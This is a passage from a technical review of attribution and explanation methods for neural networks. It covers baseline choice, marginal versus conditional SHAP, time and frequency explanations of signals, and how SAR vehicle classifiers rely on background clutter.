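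Developers can also train a network to recognise gaps. *FLORO* (2026) and *MEOX* (2026) are models for satellite data that receive a record of missing values with each image. This lets them distinguish a real reading near zero from a pixel that software set to zero because the observation failed. An explanation method could use the same record to mark a patch as missing instead of inventing a value for it. But developers have to build this in before training, and the network has to handle the particular gaps that the explanation creates. *FLORO*'s experiments don't systematically measure how stable the model is across different types of missing data.

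### What a temperature is compared with

For most networks the user still has to choose a value, and the choice can reverse a ranking even when the model is trivial. Suppose a model takes a temperature map of 1,000 grid cells and outputs their average. Each cell has a weight $w_i$ of 1/1000, and its credit relative to a baseline $\hat x_i$ is

$$w_i\,(x_i-\hat x_i).$$

| Cell | Reading | Historical mean | Credit with baseline zero | Credit with baseline historical mean |
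|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 K | 288 K | 0.290 | 0.002 |
| B | 255 K | 250 K | 0.255 | 0.005 |

With zero as the baseline, cell A contributes more because it is warmer. With the historical mean, cell B contributes more because it has warmed by 5 degrees and A by only 2. The contributions measured from zero also depend on the unit. In degrees Celsius, cell A contributes 0.017 and cell B contributes −0.018, so B now appears to lower the average. The contributions measured from the historical mean are the same in both units.

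Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, studied this effect in a trained network. Their data were 80 simulations of the Earth's climate from 1850 to 2100, which differ in natural fluctuations such as El Niño but share outside influences, including greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. The network receives one year's temperature map from one simulation, with 10,512 cells, and predicts that year's global average temperature across all 80 simulations, so its output should not depend on that simulation's natural fluctuations. The network is small, with two hidden layers of eight and five units, and its average error on ten held-out test simulations was 0.068°C.

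Mamalakis and colleagues then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022, with four different baselines.

| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Total to divide among cells | Where most of the credit falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
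| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas matter a great deal when the baseline is the nineteenth century, but little when it is a world at 0°C. Mamalakis and colleagues see no contradiction, because they think attribution has no single solution and each baseline corresponds to a different question: why 15.4°C and not 0°C, or why 15.4°C and not 14.1°C? The two-cell example supports their view, since both of its rankings are correct. A heatmap published without its baseline is therefore incomplete, and a comparison of two methods is fair only if both use the same baseline. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks gave almost identical maps here when they shared one. Some methods have a fixed baseline, such as layer-wise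 relevance propagation, which in its usual form assumes a baseline of zero.

Some questions of this kind are poor ones, though. No map in the training or test data had 0°C everywhere, so the first comparison depends on how the network behaves far outside the data it was trained and tested on. This small network happened to return about 0°C, but a larger one might return anything. Mamalakis and colleagues also reword the second question as which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880, which is a question about the climate rather than the network. The high latitudes had warmed strongly, but the heatmap gave them almost no credit, so anyone who read it as a map of warming would conclude that the polar regions had hardly changed. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be useful to the network.

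Mamalakis and colleagues think one baseline should be enough for classification networks, provided it carries no information about any class. Such a baseline is hard to imagine for flood mapping, because every pixel has to be either water or land, and any echo strength resembles one more than the other.

### Five replacements in a flood map

Schlegel and Hänsch tested how much the replacement matters for radar. They trained a U-Net on part of Sen1Floods11, a collection of satellite radar images from eleven floods. Their subset had about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels, each with a VV and a VH channel. It includes mountain shadows, which look as dark as water. To explain a prediction, they alter one patch of the image at a time and measure how the probability of water changes elsewhere. If $W$ is the set of pixels that the network labelled as water, $\Omega_i$ the altered patch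 and $y_p$ the probability of water at pixel $p$, the relevance of the patch is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|W\setminus\Omega_i|}\sum_{p\in W\setminus\Omega_i}\bigl[y_p(x)-y_p(\hat x_i)\bigr].$$

A positive score means that altering the patch lowered the network's confidence in its prediction of water around the patch. The formula leaves out the pixels inside the patch, so the map shows how each patch affects predictions elsewhere.

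The patches were squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, as well as superpixels of matching sizes. Larger patches got higher scores simply because they change more of the image. The largest square covers a sixteenth of it and the smallest 1/4,096. Large squares also included both river and bank, so their scores can't be assigned to either. Small patches and superpixels followed the rivers better, but small patches take more computing time. Covering an image once without overlaps takes 16 runs of the network with the largest squares and 4,096 with the smallest.

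The five replacement schemes were:

- the lowest value in each channel of the image
- the average value of the image's land pixels
- a single value drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the patch's surroundings
- a patch taken from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order

The lowest value produced maps with mostly positive scores everywhere, and land usually scored higher than water. This is probably because the lowest value looks like water, not because the network relies on dry ground to find floods. Covering land with that value creates a false lake that disturbs the predictions nearby, while covering real water with it changes little.

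The land average gave different results in different scenes. Schlegel and Hänsch divided the test images into five groups:

| Water cover | Typical water bodies | Effect of water patches on the prediction | Effect of land patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | Large, compact or branched | Against | None, or in favour |
| High | Wide rivers, large fragments | In favour | Against |
| Moderate | Narrow rivers, small segments | Against | None, or against |
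| Low | Tiny branches, scattered fragments | Against | None, or against |
| Extremely low | Isolated spots | In favour | None, or against |

In three of the five groups, water therefore appears to count against the prediction of water. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that the network relies on different cues in different scenes. For example, in a large flood, replacing a rough, bright stretch of water with a clean patch of land may sharpen the contrast and raise the network's confidence in the remaining water. The sign reversals are real differences between images, but their link to scene type is weaker than it looks in the table, because four of the seven properties used to form the groups were averages and spreads of the relevance scores themselves. The grouping therefore partly sorted the images by the result.

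Random local values and patches from other images gave maps much like those from the land average. This agreement is weak evidence that the maps are right, because most pixels in the data are land and all three schemes usually insert something that resembles it. Shuffling the pixels mostly highlighted shorelines, because it keeps the brightness values but destroys the boundary between water and land.

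Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test. They first deleted regions by adding Gaussian noise, a common method. The network labelled the noisy regions as water regardless of what they had originally shown, and no longer detected the real water reliably. Schlegel and Hänsch therefore replaced water pixels with the land average and land pixels with the water average, and tracked the overlap between predicted and true water on a scale where 1 is perfect.

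The maps made with the lowest value ranked land as most important, but removing land hardly affected the result. The overlap stayed close to 0.8 as the test removed the highest-ranked regions. It fell sharply only after about 60% of those regions were removed in the wettest scenes, and after 85% to 95% in scenes with moderate or low water cover. For the maps made with the land average, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of deletions in scenes with high water cover, and to a similar level within the first 10% in scenes with isolated spots of water. It declined slowly in the other three groups.

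Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps are more faithful when they rank water above land. The evidence against using the lowest value as a stand-in is fairly strong, but the test favours maps that put water first. Its score measures how much water the network still finds, and the formula appears to include the pixels already overwritten, so turning water into land would lower the score almost automatically. The relevance maps exclude the altered pixels, so a map could correctly describe each patch's influence on its surroundings and still do badly. Schlegel and Hänsch raise a similar doubt about pixel shuffling, which scored well in scenes with little water, but perhaps only because small water bodies are largely shoreline.

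### When two channels carry the same information

A replacement can be an ordinary value in itself and still be impossible next to the values around it. This is the subject of a long dispute about SHAP. The flood example at the start used a single fixed baseline for a missing feature. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also describes a version that averages over many baselines $x'$ drawn from a distribution. When the distribution is that of the data, the result is usually called marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP keeps to Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which uses only cases that match the known features:

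$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features not in $S$.

Take two radar channels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with normally distributed values and a correlation of 0.9. The model is $f=x_1$, so it never uses the second channel. Both readings are 1. The two versions differ only when the second channel is the only one known. Marginal SHAP then expects an output of 0, the mean of $x_1$. Conditional SHAP expects 0.9, because a high second channel usually comes with a high first channel. Averaging over the two orders gives

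$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.9)\bigr]=0.55,\qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.45.$$

Marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0. So conditional SHAP assigns almost half the credit to a channel that the model ignores.

Marginal SHAP has the opposite weakness because it runs the model on combinations that don't occur. In the example, the difference between the two channels has a standard deviation of 0.45 in real data. Drawing each channel separately produces a difference of more than three times that amount in about a third of pairs, compared with 0.3% of real pairs. This doesn't affect the model $f=x_1$, but a neural network may respond to such pairs in ways unrelated to its normal behaviour. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the problem with a scatter plot in which many evaluation points lie where the model had little or no training data.

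Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. For a customer who wants to know why a model refused them a loan, they recommend the marginal version, since changing a feature the model ignores won't help. They tested this by setting applicants' features to the average in order of SHAP value, and the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. That result was close to guaranteed because their model was linear. In a linear model, the marginal score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly the amount by which the output falls when the feature is set to its average. Here $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average.

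To illustrate the conditional version, they simulated patients whose response to a drug depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had left out after picking a correlated one. Chen and colleagues also showed that it can reveal proxies. In a mortality model, it gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because waist measurements and other inputs carried much of the same information.

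Marginal Shapley values are the right choice for testing whether the network uses the VH channel. Conditional values are better for finding out which channels carry information about floods, but they can credit VH even if the network doesn't use it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that marginal values are also much simpler to estimate. Conditional values require a model of how the channels vary together, and errors in that model lead to errors in the explanation.

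### Realistic replacements and the second model

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Back to the Baseline* that a replacement, or baseline, should remove the information in a region while keeping the image in distribution. They tested 11 baselines on photographs and found that the ones that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution.

The flood study's replacements have related weaknesses. The land average removes the signal of water but leaves a patch with no speckle, which is smoother than a real radar surface. Local sampling, which uses a single value drawn from the surroundings, has the same problem. Multiplying either value by random speckle would be a simple improvement. In the middle of a large flood, local sampling also replaces water with water, so it removes very little. A patch from another image has real speckle but may not fit its new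 surroundings, and Schlegel and Hänsch think it causes the largest shift of the five replacements.

Generative infilling is meant to avoid this trade-off by using a second network, trained to complete images, to fill the gap with plausible content. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) found that heatmaps made this way gave less credit to areas outside the labelled object than those made with blurring or average colours. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added infilling to three attribution methods, including LIME, and reported better localisation and deletion scores. Both studies used photographs.

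Infilling can make LIME's altered photographs more or less realistic than filling with a plain colour, depending on the network. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how far the altered photographs were from real ones, using a distance between image features where lower is better. Filling with each superpixel's average colour scored 30.5, the infilling network from Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME scored 56.5, and a newer network called LaMa scored 6.7. However, when LaMa was used to remove three rose hips from a photograph, it recreated them from traces left at the edges of the gap, and Lindl and colleagues had to widen the gap by a few pixels to get rid of them. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and faces, so radar would need its own infilling network. It would also need a new measure of realism, because the feature distance relies on a network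 trained on photographs.

Picard and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that infilling can hide the feature a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an explanation method removes some of the snow, the infilling network replaces it with more snow, and the score doesn't change. If the method removes the dog, the infilling network fills the gap with snow, and the score may rise. Similarly, an infilling network that has learned that rivers are continuous will fill a gap in a river with more river, and the heatmap will show that stretch as unimportant. The explanation now depends on the infilling network's assumptions about what belongs where, as well as on the model being explained.

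The case for accepting that dependence is strongest in medicine, where the replacement can have a clear meaning. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. Geiger and colleagues generate a healthy version of the whole recording or scan and use it as the baseline for integrated gradients. They tested two kinds of generator on manometry, chest X-rays and brain MRI, and measured the share of the attribution that fell outside the region experts had marked as diseased. Replacing a baseline of zeros with the best generated one reduced this share from 0.85 to 0.72 for manometry, from 0.92 to 0.85 for X-rays and from 0.65 to 0.60 for MRI. On the X-rays, simply blurring the image gave 0.87.

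These figures measure agreement with experts, which is plausibility, not faithfulness. The generator also affects the result. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so if the generator alters only the lesion, the lesion gets all the credit, even if the classifier partly relies on a label that the hospital printed in the corner. However, a map of the plain difference between the original and the healthy version had at least 0.87 of its total outside the marked region in all three data sets, so the classifier's gradients did contribute to the improvement.

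Completeness gives some protection, because it requires the scores to add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the real scan and the healthy version. If the output for disease falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, the heatmap's scores add up to only 0.1, and most of the evidence lies in something the generator left unchanged. Readers can notice this only if the classifier's output for the healthy version appears next to the heatmap.

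## Should a signal be explained in time, in frequency or in both?

Before choosing a baseline, users of an explanation method must decide what the features are. In a waveform, the default feature is a single sample, the value recorded at one moment. Samples work well for a model that responds to a brief event such as a click, but badly for one that responds to a rhythm or a pitch, because a steady 200 Hz hum repeats the same cycle 200 times a second and no cycle matters more than another.

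### A detector for one pitch

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal of $N$ samples as $N$ waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a complex coefficient that records its strength and phase:

$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-i2\pi kn/N}.$$

Take a detector whose output is the squared strength of one component, $f(x)=|X_k|^2$, and feed it a cosine of that frequency, $x_n=\cos(\omega n)$ with $\omega=2\pi k/N$. Then $X_k=N/2$ and the output is $N^2/4$. The gradient for sample $n$ is $N\cos(\omega n)$ at the input and shrinks evenly to zero along the straight line to a baseline of zeros, so its average is half that. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the sample's value:

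$$\mathrm{IG}_n=\frac N2\cos^2(\omega n).$$

With eight samples and one cycle, the output is 16 and the credit looks like this:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Credit | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the cosine arrives a quarter of a cycle later, the output is still 16, but samples 0 and 4 now get no credit and samples 2 and 6 get the most. The peaks in the map therefore depend on when the wave arrived, even though arrival time doesn't affect the detector's output. Occlusion has a similar problem, because setting one sample out of 1,000 to zero lowers the output by at most 0.4%.

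In frequency coordinates, all the credit goes to component $k$ and its mirror image $N-k$, which always accompanies it in a real-valued signal. Each gets $N^2/8$, or 8 in the example.

This frequency map is correct, but it looks so clean partly because of the input. Integrated gradients scales each component's attribution by the component's size, and a pure cosine has only two nonzero components, so those two get all the attribution whatever the model does. A model that outputs sample 0 would produce the same two peaks, even though its output doesn't depend on pitch. Its time map would show the difference by giving all the attribution to sample 0. A frequency map is more informative about the model when the recording also contains strong frequencies that the model could have used but didn't.

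### Moving attributions through a transform

A network trained on waveforms can be explained in frequency without retraining. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) put two layers in front of the network. The first applies the Fourier transform and the second reverses it, so the network receives the same waveform and gives the same output. Between the two layers, the signal is represented as frequencies, so an attribution method can stop there and score frequencies instead of time points. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) uses the same approach because heatmaps over waveforms are hard to interpret.

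Vielhaben and colleagues worked out the rule for layer-wise relevance propagation. Let $r_k$ and $\varphi_k$ be the strength and phase of component $k$, scaled so that each sample is a sum of waves:

$$x_n=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_k r_k\cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi kn}N+\varphi_k\Bigr).$$

If sample $n$ has relevance $R_n$, each wave receives a share of it in proportion to what that wave contributed to the sample. Adding up the shares over all samples gives

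$$R_k=\frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n\cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi kn}N+\varphi_k\Bigr)\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

The total relevance stays the same. Where $x_n$ is close to zero, the software adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio stable.

For sounds that change over time, the short-time Fourier transform cuts the signal into windows and transforms each one to produce the grid of a spectrogram. Short windows locate an event precisely in time but blur its frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues measured this effect with a network that detects which of four frequencies are present in a signal of 2,560 samples. The table shows the share of positive relevance that fell on the right frequencies.

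| Coordinates | Little noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the whole signal | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Windows half as long as the signal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Windows a quarter as long | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Windows a tenth as long | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Each column uses the same network, and only the coordinates change. The slowest of the four waves completes five cycles in the whole signal but only half a cycle in the shortest window, so no single component of that window can represent that wave.

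The method also exposed a planted shortcut. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every training recording of the spoken word "zero", and the trained network labeled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit was spoken. The only sign of this in the time map was some relevance in the silence before and after the word, whereas the frequency map showed relevance concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

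Their second case is less certain. For a network that classifies heartbeats, the time map of a normal beat highlighted the sharp spike that cardiologists also look at, but the frequency map assigned much of the relevance to frequency zero, the recording's average level. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a shortcut. But the rule multiplies by $r_k$, and any recording whose average is far from zero has a large component at frequency zero, so the relevance there may reflect the size of that component rather than a shortcut. Shifting the recordings up or down and checking whether the predicted class changes would show whether the network relies on the average level.

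Applying a Fourier transform to a finished time map is a different operation and can give the wrong frequency. The map of the cosine detector is $\frac N4(1+\cos 2\omega n)$, so its transform peaks at zero and at twice the true frequency, and a detector for 200 Hz would seem to respond to 400 Hz. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) transforms the finished map, but first changes integrated gradients to multiply by the absolute value of the input, so that negative samples don't flip the sign of the credit. For a finely sampled cosine, this moves the main peak to the right frequency but leaves a false peak, a fifth as high, at three times that frequency. The change also breaks completeness, and in the eight-sample example the scores sum to 0 instead of 16.

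### Integrated gradients in any coordinates

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) extends integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform $T$. The method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, treats the model as a function of the new coordinates, $g(z)=f(T^{-1}(z))$, and follows a straight line from the transformed baseline $\hat z$ to the transformed input $z$.

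Fourier coefficients are complex, which causes a difficulty, because a function with real outputs has no ordinary complex derivative unless it is constant. Kechris and colleagues therefore write $z=p+iq$, treat the real part $p$ and the imaginary part $q$ as two separate inputs, and add their scores:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=\int_0^1\Bigl[\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_j}(p_j-\hat p_j)+\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_j}(q_j-\hat q_j)\Bigr]dt.$$

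The scores still sum to $f(x)-f(\hat x)$. Kechris and colleagues show that, for the Fourier transform, the method is equivalent to adding Vielhaben and colleagues' layer to ordinary integrated gradients. The practical gain comes from using other transforms, as the three demonstrations illustrate.

The first uses the Fourier transform to explain a network that estimates heart rate from a wristband's optical sensor, whose signal also contains rhythms from arm movements. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the explanation attributed it to the heart rate and twice the heart rate. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the explanation attributed it to frequencies unrelated to the heart. Across recordings from 15 people, deleting the 3% of frequencies ranked most important changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared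 with 10 for the top 3% of time samples and 9 for randomly chosen frequencies.

The gap between 66 and 10 is partly due to the regular rhythm of pulses, most of which can be captured by a few frequencies but not by a few samples. The random frequencies are a fairer comparison, but most of them are probably weak. A baseline that deletes the strongest frequencies, chosen without using the network, would show how much the attributions add.

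In the second demonstration, a network detects epileptic seizures from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. Independent component analysis estimates the separate sources by assuming they are statistically independent. In the example recording, the map attributed most of the prediction to the component that contained most of the seizure activity. Across recordings, keeping only the component with the highest attribution changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for keeping only a random component. Deleting the top component changed it by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for deleting a random one.

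In the third example, Kechris and colleagues explain TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, on an artificial series with a rising trend and a repeating cycle. For a distant forecast, the contribution credited to the trend differed from the true trend by 21%, and the contribution credited to the cycle differed from the true cycle by 5.1%. They conclude that the model underestimates the trend. They could make this comparison because they generated the series and knew its true trend and cycle, which a user with real data wouldn't know.

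### Removing cells from a spectrogram

Both approaches above need access to the network's gradients or layers, but SpectralX, the framework introduced in *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024), needs only its outputs. It computes a spectrogram, replaces some of the cells, converts the result back to a waveform and runs the network on it. LIME, Kernel SHAP or any similar method can choose the cells and compute the scores.

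Time maps and time-frequency maps scored about the same. Averaged over nine data sets, removing the top feature found by Chung and colleagues' own method lowered the class probability by 0.147 in time and 0.154 in time and frequency, with standard deviations across three classifiers of 0.04 and 0.08. The corresponding drops were 0.139 and 0.146 for LIME, and 0.131 and 0.128 for Kernel SHAP. Chung and colleagues argue that similar scores favour the spectrogram, because removing a stretch of time removes every frequency in it, while removing a spectrogram cell removes only one band. That is a reasonable argument that the features are more precise, but it doesn't show that they are ranked more faithfully.

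They also report that the top features in the spectrogram were more stable under noise. However, they added noise to the waveform for one set of maps and to the signal strengths in the spectrogram for the other, so the two sets weren't tested under equivalent noise.

The window length matters more than the choice between time and time-frequency. On one set of heart recordings, the drop from removing the top cell was 0.042 with windows of 16 samples, 0.060 with 64 and 0.159 with 128. Each cell covers more of the signal when the window is longer, so part of this increase comes from deleting more of the signal.

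When windows overlap, each sample belongs to more than one of them. If a method deletes a cell from one window, the reconstructed waveform keeps some of the deleted sound, because the neighbouring windows also contain part of it. Vielhaben and colleagues avoided this in their deletion tests by using windows that don't overlap, but the sharp edges of those windows spread each frequency into neighbouring frequencies.

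### What the uncertainty principle can prove

Some models respond to both a brief event and a rhythm. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, look for such cases with a theorem from signal processing. A signal and its Fourier transform can't both be concentrated in a few places. If $N_t$ samples and $N_f$ frequencies are non-zero, then

$$N_tN_f\ge N.$$

A click lasts a single sample but contains every frequency, while a pure tone has one frequency (and its negative counterpart) but fills the whole recording.

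Attribution maps rarely contain exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version that ignores small values. Scale each map so that its squared scores sum to 1. Let $\varepsilon_t^2$ be the part of that sum outside the $N_t$ highest-scoring samples, and $\varepsilon_f^2$ the part outside the $N_f$ highest-scoring frequencies. For a signal and its transform,

$$N_tN_f\ge N\bigl(1-(\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_f)\bigr)^2$$

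whenever $\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_f$ is below 1. Suppose a recording has 1,000 samples and both $\varepsilon$ values are 0.1, which leaves 1% of each sum outside. The product must then be at least 640, so a time map concentrated on 20 samples requires a frequency map spread over at least 32 frequencies. Rezaei and colleagues compute the two maps separately and test every pair of $N_t$ and $N_f$. If any pair breaks the bound, they conclude that the maps highlight different features and that users should see both.

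They tested the idea on artificial signals containing a short distinctive shape, a distinctive rhythm, or both. Violations should be common only in signals that contain both. The table gives the percentage of signals with a violation for DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input. Each cell shows the two classes separately.

| Network | Shape and rhythm | Shape only | Rhythm only |
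|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| ResNet | 76 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| InceptionTime | 78 / 8 | 42 / 44 | 6 / 2 |
| Transformer | 8 / 10 | 0 / 6 | 24 / 14 |

Only the first class in ResNet behaves as expected. Rezaei and colleagues explain the violations in InceptionTime by showing that the network also responds to some rhythms they had added as distractions. They stress that the absence of a violation proves nothing, since the fully connected network produced no violations even though it had learned both features.

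The attribution method matters even more. LIME violated the bound in 64% to 100% of cases on every network and data set, because the software keeps only a few features whichever coordinates it uses. Plain gradients never violated it. When the coordinates change by a Fourier transform, the gradient changes by one too, so the two gradient maps are a Fourier pair and the theorem applies to them. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that gradients obey the bound because they have no baseline, but the Fourier relationship is a more exact reason. The averaged gradients inside integrated gradients also form a Fourier pair, so that method can violate the bound only in its last step, when it multiplies them by the input.

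A violation therefore shows that neither map can replace the other, but not that the model has learned two features. For example, a model might output the last sample of a constant signal. The time map gives all the credit to that sample and the frequency map gives all of it to frequency zero, so $N_tN_f=1$, far below $N$. The maps highlight different patterns, as Rezaei and colleagues say, but the model uses only one number.

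In Rezaei and colleagues' tests on real data with integrated gradients, networks that forecast electricity demand violated the bound in 39% to 95% of cases, compared with at most 3% for networks that classify heart and breathing recordings. For pedestrian counts and hourly temperatures, the researchers take such pairs of time and frequency maps as a sign that the forecasts use both the latest value and a rhythm. But a network that merely repeated the latest value would produce similar maps, because the frequency map would divide that value among the rhythms that make it up.

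Retraining gives firmer evidence that a model can use both time and frequency information. Kraus and colleagues planted two shortcuts in a set of sleep recordings, a short pattern at a fixed time and a faint wave running through the whole recording. They then added a training penalty on attribution to one shortcut or both. Accuracy on clean test data was 0.10 without a penalty, 0.24 with a penalty in time, 0.04 with a penalty in frequency and 0.48 with both. A network trained without the shortcuts reached 0.62. These results show that correcting a model only in time or only in frequency can leave it free to rely on a shortcut in the other. Kraus and colleagues knew where the shortcuts were, so the experiment doesn't test whether a person would find them on the maps.

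### Choosing the coordinates

Kechris and colleagues let the user choose the transform and warn that a poor choice produces clean but misleading maps. An engineer who expects the answer to be a frequency will choose a transform whose map can show only frequencies. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to show whichever map is sparsest. This keeps the user's expectations out of the choice, but it is sound only if sparser maps are better.

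Kechris and colleagues' own results contradict that assumption. For a network that recognises spoken digits, they measured complexity by the entropy of the map, which is low when a few features get most of the credit. Lower scores are better for both complexity and faithfulness.

| Coordinates | Complexity | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 6.31 | 0.190 |
| Time and frequency | 5.14 | 0.099 |
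| Wavelets (short waves of different lengths) | 1.30 | 0.254 |
| Cepstrum (a transform of the spectrum's logarithm) | 4.22 | 0.097 |

Wavelets give by far the tidiest map and the worst faithfulness score. The coordinates are not strictly comparable in either column, because they have different numbers of features and removing a wavelet changes the sound differently from removing a frequency.

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods in the same time-frequency coordinates. Its method, XACT, searches for the smallest smooth set of spectrogram cells that preserves the model's prediction. XACT was the most precise method on artificial telephone tones, where the right answer is known. Its two highest-scoring cells were correct 97% of the time, compared with 93% for FreqRISE, which averages over thousands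 of random masks, and 84% for layer-wise relevance propagation.

On sleep recordings, the ranking of the methods changed. XACT's maps had 55% of the maximum possible entropy and FreqRISE's had 99%, so FreqRISE spread importance almost evenly across the spectrogram. Yet deleting cells in FreqRISE's order gave an average class probability of 0.12, against 0.33 for XACT (lower is better). Frehr and colleagues don't consider this a clear win for FreqRISE, because restoring its top cells quickly raised the probability of the correct class to 0.95, although the classifier is right only 80% of the time, and because FreqRISE builds its maps by a procedure much like the test. When they restored only the top 1% of cells, XACT did best. A user who wants only the few most important cells could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one who wants the whole spectrogram ranked.

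## Do heatmap methods redesigned for radar explain better?

Several teams have rewritten Grad-CAM itself for radar images, instead of only changing the coordinates of its explanations. Their main complaint is that its heatmaps are too coarse. They usually test on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. The vehicles are about 6 to 10 metres long, and each pixel covers 30 centimetres. *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the VGG16 network that reduces an image 128 pixels wide to a final grid of 4 by 4 cells. Each cell is then 9.6 metres wide and can hold an entire tank, so the heatmap can't separate the turret from the hull.

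A network can rely on some parts of a vehicle more than others. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues moved a black square 11 pixels wide across MSTAR images in steps of 5 pixels and recorded how often a network still named the vehicle correctly. For several tanks and carriers, accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret. The sides facing the radar, which return the strongest echoes, also mattered. A radar engineer would learn more from a heatmap sharp enough to show these parts than from a blob over the whole vehicle.

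The redesigned methods are also meant to remove the background from the heatmap. Whether this improves the explanation depends on what the network has learned.

### What a network can learn from the grass

Radar echoes from the ground around a vehicle are called clutter. MSTAR's vehicles stood on flat grassland, and the training and test images show very similar ground. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, leaving a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames correctly identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the central 64 by 64 pixels reached 98.5%. Either part of the image is enough for a high score, so these results don't show how much a network trained on complete images relies on each.

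Belloni and colleagues trained the network on complete images and hid regions only during testing. Accuracy fell from 98% to 65% without the shadow, 33% without the clutter and 27% without the vehicle. Some of the drop comes from the black fill, which was absent from the training images. With the clutter hidden, the network still recognised 99% of the ZSU anti-aircraft guns but only 4% of the 2S1 howitzers. It may have learned what a ZSU looks like, or it may label most images with a black background "ZSU". Belloni and colleagues suspect a similar default for the ZIL truck, which the network recognised 97% of the time from clutter alone.

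Shapley values measure how much each region of an image contributes to a network's output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, treated vehicle, shadow and clutter as three features, so they could calculate the values exactly from only eight combinations. They filled missing regions with faint random noise instead of black, because black resembles a shadow. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution across eight networks, and for more than the vehicle in four of them. All eight scored at least 92% on the test images. The exact shares depend on how missing regions are filled, but a large contribution from clutter agrees with the other experiments.

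Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the ratio between the vehicle's brightness and the clutter's. This ratio differs between classes, and the differences are similar in the training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter to make the ratio similar for all classes, the clutter's share of the credit fell. The networks with the most parameters still relied on clutter, probably on its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

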